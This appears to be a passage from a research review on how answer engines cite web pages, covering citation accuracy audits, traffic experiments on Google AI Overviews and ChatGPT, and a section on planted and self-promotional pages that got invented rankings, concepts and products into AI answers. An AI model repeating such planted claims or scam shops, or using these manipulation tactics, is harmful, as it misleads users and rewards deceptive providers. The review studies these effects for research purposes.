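Suppose an engine cites the headphone maker's page in 20% of answers, and a rewrite raises this to 25%. If the maker checks one answer before the rewrite and one after, it has a 20% chance of seeing a gain, a 15% chance of seeing a loss, and a 65% chance of seeing no change. A rewrite with no effect would still appear to produce a gain 16% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point rise at the usual significance level, the maker would need about 1,100 answers before the rewrite and as many after. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% would take about 80 before and 80 after.

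The five-point rise still brings the maker 500 more citations on average if 10,000 people ask the question, whether or not the maker can measure them. Randomness mainly makes it harder to learn which changes work, so it should discourage small changes in wording more than crude gaming with a large effect, such as publishing the only page on an invented subject.

But honest work may also have small effects. If the earbud maker tests its product on runners and can't detect the five points this adds, it has less reason to pay for another test. The reward is somewhat steadier for providers who only want a mention. Schulte and colleagues found a day-to-day overlap of 0.45 to 0.59 for the brands in an answer, compared with 0.34 to 0.42 for its sources.

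Real turnover weakens the reward for lasting work more directly. In an earlier example, a test cost 4 and stayed useful for five rounds, or 0.8 per round, while a trick cost 1 and needed replacing every round. If the engine permanently drops 40% of pages after each round, regardless of quality, the test is useful for 2.3 rounds on average and costs 1.73 per useful round, so the trick is cheaper. Their costs are equal when the engine drops about 11% of pages per round. At the 4% that Mehri and colleagues estimate, the test would still be cheaper, but their checks were only days apart and a test may need months to recover its cost.

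### Whether citations support the claims

To reward accuracy, an engine has to credit the pages that supplied its facts. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery broke their AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each one with the cited pages. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support: no cited page mentioned 7.0%, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the sources disagreed about 1.4%. Two people checked a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and found 98 correct.

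The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower, because the researchers couldn't read social media and video pages, and weather forecasts changed before they could save the pages. If the social media and video pages supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Sources supported claims most often on health questions, at 94.8%. Support depended little on the sources' credibility, so choosing more credible sources wouldn't by itself make an engine represent them faithfully.

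Other products do worse, though the measures differ. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited answer engines and "deep research" tools, which search for longer and write reports, and found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research reports from 14 models. The links mostly worked and led to relevant pages, but the reports scored lowest on whether the cited pages supported their claims, and that score fell as the models searched more.

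*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), by Vykopal and colleagues, examines both the credibility of the assistants' sources and how well those sources support the responses. According to Martinez, the share of credible sources ranged from 71.4% to 86.3%, depending on the assistant and the topic.

An answer can also accurately repeat a source that is false. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner, and an AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but the claim that he had won appeared in only one, a post from a satirical Facebook account.

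### Planted and self-promoting pages

That post was presumably a joke for human readers. A planted page is better evidence of manipulation because whoever planted it knows that the claim is false and appears nowhere else.

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain described such a test in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. Germain had published an article on a personal website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. It put Germain first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the ranking. Anthropic's Claude didn't, according to the extract in CleanTechnica (2026). Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for this subject, so the article had almost no competition.

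Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports a later test in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that answer engines already cite. Four engines cited it within a week, but most of the researchers' posts on other topics had no such success. An invented brand of earbuds would be easy to get into answers to searches for its name, but getting it into the answer to "best earbuds for running" should be much harder because many real pages compete there.

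Commercial manipulators in China have done something similar. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a Beijing Youth Daily article on the contest behind AI recommendations, describes a 15 March 2026 exposé of firms that mass-produced reviews and invented experts, including fake doctors from leading hospitals. An unnamed AI platform recommended a smart wristband that didn't exist. The trade was still going in June, and the publicity had brought it more attention. Sellers had stopped offering to "influence model answers" and were using gentler terms such as "source management".

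Many of the customers are small or new brands that can't afford advertising on large platforms. The firms ask the AI about a product before and after their campaign, and treat the brand's appearance as basic proof of delivery. Random variation makes this test easy to pass. If a brand has a 20% chance of appearing in any one answer, it will appear at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time.

Publishers also promote their own real products in pages that answer engines cite. The *Self-Promotional Content Data Study*, by the marketing firms Minuttia and Convex Works, covers 18,084 questions about software on Google Search and five AI products. Many of the cited pages were lists of the best tools for some purpose. Depending on the platform, between 34% and 47% of these lists promoted the publisher's own product. Of the self-promotional lists, 87% ranked that product first, and only 16% clearly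 disclosed the connection. Competing products can't all be the best in their category, so many of these rankings must be wrong or at least very generous. But vendors published lists like these for ordinary search long before answer engines existed, and the study can't show what the engines would have recommended without them.

Some risky pages may not target answer engines. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Sites that impersonated real shops, revived defunct ones or sold knockoffs appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper against it. Smaller brands were the most likely to lose out to these sites.

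Auditors can't easily work out an engine's citation rule from the pages it cites. Suppose an engine cites a page if it supplied useful facts or if its wording closely matches the finished answer. Among cited pages, those with few useful facts will tend to have closely matching wording. An auditor who studies only these pages could conclude that pages with more useful facts generally match the answer's wording less closely, even if the two traits are unrelated on the web as a whole. Mehri and colleagues show that collecting more answers doesn't remove this kind of bias. Outsiders would need to know which pages the engine considered and rejected, and the citation lists they captured don't include those pages.

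### Anti-manipulation policies and enforcement

According to PPC Land (2026), Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its spam policies cover AI Overviews, AI Mode and other generated answers in Search. The policies' definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The change extended existing rules to AI answers and added no new ones. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get into these answers.

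Germain's article seems to break this rule. A vendor that ranks its own product first is harder to judge, because the policy is about deception and manipulation, and the vendor may sincerely believe in its product. Most of these lists lack disclosure, which weakens that defence.

Penalizing providers in both search and AI answers could deter established ones from inventing figures. In the earlier audit example, the engine had to catch 30% of invented figures when the headphone maker risked losing only a citation worth 10. If the maker would also lose ordinary search traffic worth 90, the engine needs to catch only 3%.

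Evidence of enforcement is thin. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google finished a spam update in June 2026, but a general update doesn't show that Google removed anyone for manipulating AI answers. Google may also limit the damage by withholding answers. Grossman and colleagues saw AI Overviews for 4.8% of searches that had started trending within the past five days, and for 12.7% of older ones. They suggest that the lower rate may be a safeguard against false reports on subjects with few sources so far. None of these audits measured how often Google catches a manipulative page, so they can't establish whether that rate reaches even the 3% in the example.

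## Field experiments and traffic data on users and providers

Audits show which pages an engine cites, but not what people do after reading the answer. Studies of clicks and visits bear on three questions that people often treat as one: whether users are better off today, whether providers lose traffic, and whether content gets worse later. A randomized experiment has shown that Google's AI Overviews reduce traffic to providers. It also gives some causal evidence about users, but only about how satisfied they feel. There seems to be no causal evidence yet on whether content gets worse.

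### Hiding AI Overviews at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States in January 2026 and recorded their browsing for two weeks. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they searched with Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. They installed a browser extension that assigned each of them at random to one of three groups:

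- 396 people saw Google's results as usual;
- 374 saw the results without AI Overviews, because the extension removed them and moved the other results up to fill the gap;
- 295 went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

The extension recorded when Google would have shown an overview, even if the extension then hid it, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of searches with and without one. They counted clicks on unpaid links to outside websites from anywhere on the results page, and called a search "zero-click" if it produced none. A search that led only to an ad or Google Images would still count as zero-click.

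The April 2026 version of the paper gives these averages:

| Type of search | Outside clicks per search, overviews shown | Outside clicks per search, overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google would show an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| – at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| – lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google would not show an overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

A revision in June changed the main figures slightly. According to PPC Land, an overview cut outside clicks from 0.62 to 0.37 per search, a fall of 39.8%, and raised the share of zero-click searches from 54% to 73%, a relative increase of 34.5%. These percentages apply only to the roughly 41% of searches that trigger an overview. Across all searches, the fall in the table is about 19%.

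The April version doesn't give confidence intervals for its headline percentages, but it gives a standard error for total clicks per person. On searches that would trigger an overview, people who saw overviews made an average of 16 outside clicks in two weeks, and people who didn't made 7.6 more (95% interval about 3.6 to 11.5). If we treat the average of 16 as exact, overviews removed between 18% and 42% of these clicks, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

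Two checks support the conclusion that overviews reduce clicks. Clicks barely differed between the groups on searches that wouldn't trigger an overview. The researchers also switched people's assignments after the first two weeks. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that clicks then fell among people who began seeing overviews and rose among people who stopped seeing them.

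### Which visits disappear

The top-ranked pages lost the most clicks. When an overview appeared above the results, clicks on the first result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. In the earlier experiment with a mock search engine, a summary with citations also roughly halved the chance that people looked at the first result.

The losses also came mainly from searches for information. Google showed overviews for 53% of these searches, but for only 6% of searches by people who wanted to buy or do something. The researchers found no measurable loss on searches of the second kind, although that sample was smaller. The headphone maker's order page is therefore probably safer than its page of test results, which answers questions that an overview can also answer.

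The experiment doesn't support Google's argument that overviews mostly remove visits in which people leave a page almost immediately. With or without overviews, about four in ten clicks led back to the results page and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds. Time on the page didn't differ measurably either.

Links inside the overviews replaced few of the lost visits. Agarwal and Sen report that these links produced about 8% of all clicks. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a panel of Google users clicked a cited source on 1% of visits to a results page with an overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

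The panel study isn't randomized, so the searches that trigger overviews might have produced fewer clicks anyway. The experiment suggests this bias is small. With overviews hidden, searches that would have triggered one averaged 0.61 clicks, almost as many as the 0.66 for other searches.

The experiment covered paid volunteers on desktop computers in one country, and people may behave differently on phones. It hid overviews from only a few hundred people, far too few for any provider to notice and change what it publishes.

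### Losses and gains for whole sites

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the effect of Google's AI overviews on visits to Wikipedia. Google made overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until 2025. The researchers compared monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and did the same for about 530,000 articles in English and French. After the launch, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month.

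Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss came from American readers, their visits from search fell by 12% to 14%, which is closer than the overall loss to the experiment's 19% across all searches. This estimate is rough because Google also launched overviews in other countries during 2024. The study's main weakness is that something else may have reduced search traffic in English, but not in German or French, at about the same time.

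Overviews don't hurt every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found more comments and more people commenting in Reddit communities after exposure to overviews. Reddit often doesn't rank near the top of ordinary results, so it had less to lose from an overview placed above them. It also had more to gain from links inside overviews, because it is one of the sources they cite and link most often.

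### Visits from ChatGPT and the searches it replaces

An assistant such as ChatGPT can send visitors to providers, but it can also replace searches that would have sent them visitors. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) studied both effects in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, using records of American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025, when OpenAI was adding web search to ChatGPT.

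People went on to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google queries. The gap was similar within the same household and between sessions amid similar kinds of browsing. But the comparison is imperfect because some ChatGPT sessions need no website, which lowers ChatGPT's rate, and a session can contain many questions, which raises it. ChatGPT's monthly rate rose during the study from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7%.

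Sites that depend on advertising got a share of ChatGPT's visitors that was 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's. Reference, academic and software sites got larger shares. ChatGPT's visitors also spread over more sites than Google's, so small sites may get a larger share of a much smaller number of visitors.

Shi and colleagues compared households that started using ChatGPT regularly with households that started later, to see whether it replaces ordinary searches. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for the first four weeks, but by weeks 20 to 30 they had fallen by 13.8 a week, or 39%. At the rate Google searches lead to website visits, the lost searches would have led to visits about 4.3 times a week. ChatGPT sessions lead to visits so much less often that a household would need about 80 a week to replace those visits.

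Households choose when to start, though, and whatever prompted them, perhaps a new project or a job search, might have changed their searches anyway. Shi and colleagues therefore also used a date that households didn't choose, 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. They compared 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account to 429 that used Google's Gemini instead. ChatGPT use rose, but ordinary searches showed no detectable change, with a 95% interval from about four fewer to four more a week. Among households that had searched relatively little before, ordinary searches fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%. This is better evidence than the comparison by starting date, but it depends on Gemini users being a good guide to what ChatGPT users would otherwise have done.

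*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) applies the starting-date comparison to 2,041 households that started using language models in 2022 and 2023. From about 20 weeks after adoption, they made over 20% fewer searches. Visits to smaller websites fell, but visits to the most popular ones didn't. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, lost visits, while Wikipedia and Reddit showed no significant change. Most language models at the time couldn't search the web or link to it, so these results are about models that answer from memory rather than answer engines.

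### Whether users are better off

After two weeks, Agarwal and Sen's participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easy it was to find things. People with and without overviews gave almost identical ratings, about 4 out of 5, and searched about equally often. If overviews made search much better, some difference should have appeared.

The survey is a crude test, however, because it covered Google in general, and more than 95% of people in these two groups either hadn't noticed a change or weren't sure. It also didn't measure whether they had found correct answers. People may have been equally satisfied with fewer clicks because they got the same information with less effort, or because they accepted wrong answers without noticing. In the earlier audit, 11% of the claims in AI Overviews lacked proper support.

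People in the AI Mode group rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower than people with ordinary Google did. But the extension sent them to AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted to find a particular website, and many quit or found a way around it. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence of how satisfied people are when they choose an answer engine for the questions that suit it.

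Data on what people choose to use are more favourable to answer engines. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search. This much use suggests that people find it useful, although they can't account for errors they don't notice. Results from shopping and travel platforms are mixed. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite one study in which generative search increased purchases on Meituan, a Chinese services platform. In another study they cite, an assistant that reasons before it answers led to fewer bookings on a travel site than one that doesn't.

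Accuracy is easier to measure when researchers know the right answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered eight questions with help from an AI system that was right half the time, and the researchers recorded accuracy, time spent and clicks on sources. Every participant had the system's help, so the experiment compares different kinds of AI answers and can't show whether people do better with an answer engine than with ordinary search.

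Showing users better evidence may not protect them either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that breaks an answer about academic papers into claims and shows the evidence for each. Its 26 participants trusted the language model less with the tool, but they didn't rely on the model significantly less in their writing. The study was small, and participants had little time to learn the tool. If the result holds more widely, providers can't count on readers to reject an answer built on weak sources, even when the weakness is visible.

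### What providers have done so far

Lower traffic gives providers less reason to invest, as the earlier models assume, but providers may respond in other ways. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman studied news publishers up to May 2024. About 75% of the top publishers instructed AI companies' crawlers not to access their sites, mostly from mid-2023 onwards. They compared each publisher that blocked crawlers with publishers that hadn't yet done so or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking.

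Part of that fall could be lost bot visits, since the traffic estimates may include them. A separate panel of human browsing also showed a fall of about 7%, but with much more uncertainty. The bigger problem is that publishers chose when to block, so whatever prompted the decision may also have affected their traffic.

The timing also casts doubt on Zhao and Berman's suggestion that publishers lost visits mainly because AI answers mentioned them less. As Padilla and colleagues point out, almost all language models before the end of 2023 answered from fixed training data. A new block on crawlers could hardly have changed those answers within six weeks. The 7% loss is therefore weak evidence of what a publisher would lose by blocking an answer engine today.

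Zhao and Berman found no sign that publishers were cutting back on content. Publishers didn't speed up their output of text, and editorial jobs made up a growing share of their new job postings. Interactive elements on their pages grew by 68% relative to retail websites, perhaps because a language model can't easily reproduce them. Advertising and tracking components grew by 50%, which readers may like less. All of this happened before AI Overviews, so it can't show how publishers respond to the much larger losses since then.

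Sites that depend on volunteers may be more fragile. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies that found less participation and fewer new questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's launch. They also cite weaker evidence that editing fell on some Wikipedia articles. The questions still posted on Stack Overflow may be no worse, because people may take only the easy ones to ChatGPT.

None of these studies measures whether new pages have become less accurate or contain less first-hand work. Google could find out by withholding overviews from a random set of topics for a year or two and comparing what providers publish on those topics with what they publish on others. The topics would have to be broad enough for providers to notice the difference in traffic.

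### Whether GEO brings visitors

Most experiments on GEO measure only citations. In *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) studied real visits from ChatGPT to Glasp, the company they work for. Glasp has hundreds of thousands of pages that summarize YouTube videos. In January 2026 it began turning the page titles into questions and rewriting the opening summaries as short, direct answers. It also merged duplicate URLs and created missing pages that AI crawlers had requested.

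Between January and May, visits from ChatGPT to these pages grew 6.1-fold. GEO doesn't explain the whole increase, because visits to the rest of the site, which Glasp hadn't optimized, grew 3.5-fold as ChatGPT became more popular. Relative to those other pages, visits to the optimized pages rose about 1.75-fold. A weekly analysis that allows for earlier trends estimates a 1.82-fold jump in January, with a 95% interval from 1.31 to 2.54.

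Watanabe and Nakayashiki then ran a placebo test. They estimated the jump at various dates in the second half of 2025, before Glasp had changed anything, as if the changes had happened then. The p-value was 0.16, well above the usual limit of 0.05, and the largest false jump was slightly bigger than the real one. False jumps could be this large because the ratio of visits to the video pages to visits to the rest of the site shifted widely without any intervention, rising from 0.95 in July 2025 to 2.02 in October. Watanabe and Nakayashiki call their result suggestive rather than conclusive.

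Even if the gain is real, some of it may come from the new pages rather than from better wording. The package also mixes changes that help readers, such as a direct answer at the top, with changes that may not, such as a title phrased as a question.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), compared Glasp's video pages that had an article with those that had none. Over four weeks in October and November 2026, pages with an article received about 2.4 times as many visits from people arriving from AI assistants, adjusted for earlier demand and the age of the video. ChatGPT's own repeat requests did not differ reliably between the two groups, so a provider who counts an assistant's requests in the server logs may learn little about how many people will follow. Glasp had mostly written articles for videos already in demand, so demand may still explain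 some of the gap in visits, and an empty page is a very low standard for comparison.

### An experiment that would isolate gaming

The traffic studies measure what happens when people get a generated answer. The headphone maker could lose just as many visits to a summary built entirely from honest pages as to one built from padded pages. To measure gaming, researchers would have to keep showing a generated answer and change only how providers write its sources.

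To measure the effect on providers, site owners could randomly assign their pages to stay as they are, get a rewrite that adds no information, or get new, tested information in plain wording. The gains over the unchanged pages would show the return from gaming and from substantive improvement, respectively. Watanabe and Nakayashiki propose a simpler version, in which a site rewrites most of its eligible pages and leaves a random subset alone, but they haven't run it.

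*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) proposes a more detailed design with five versions of each page: the original, one with added headings, one with added evidence, one closer to the user's intent, and a full rewrite. The design would show which features get pages cited on live engines, but it doesn't separate true evidence from invented evidence or measure visits.

Because pages in the same answer compete for credit, any such experiment would have to randomize whole topics as well as pages. One in ten providers could rewrite their pages in some topics, and nearly all could in others, to show whether the gains shrink on live engines as more providers rewrite, as they did in the laboratory.

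To measure how gaming affects users, researchers could use an extension like Agarwal and Sen's to replace the engine's answer with one of two others. One group would see an answer generated from the pages as they stand, and the other would see an answer generated from the same pages after reviewers had removed empty phrases and claims that the provider couldn't support. Both groups would read a generated answer, so any difference between them would come from the gaming. This would also avoid planting false claims on the web. The researchers could ask which earbuds people bought and, a month later, whether they had kept them.
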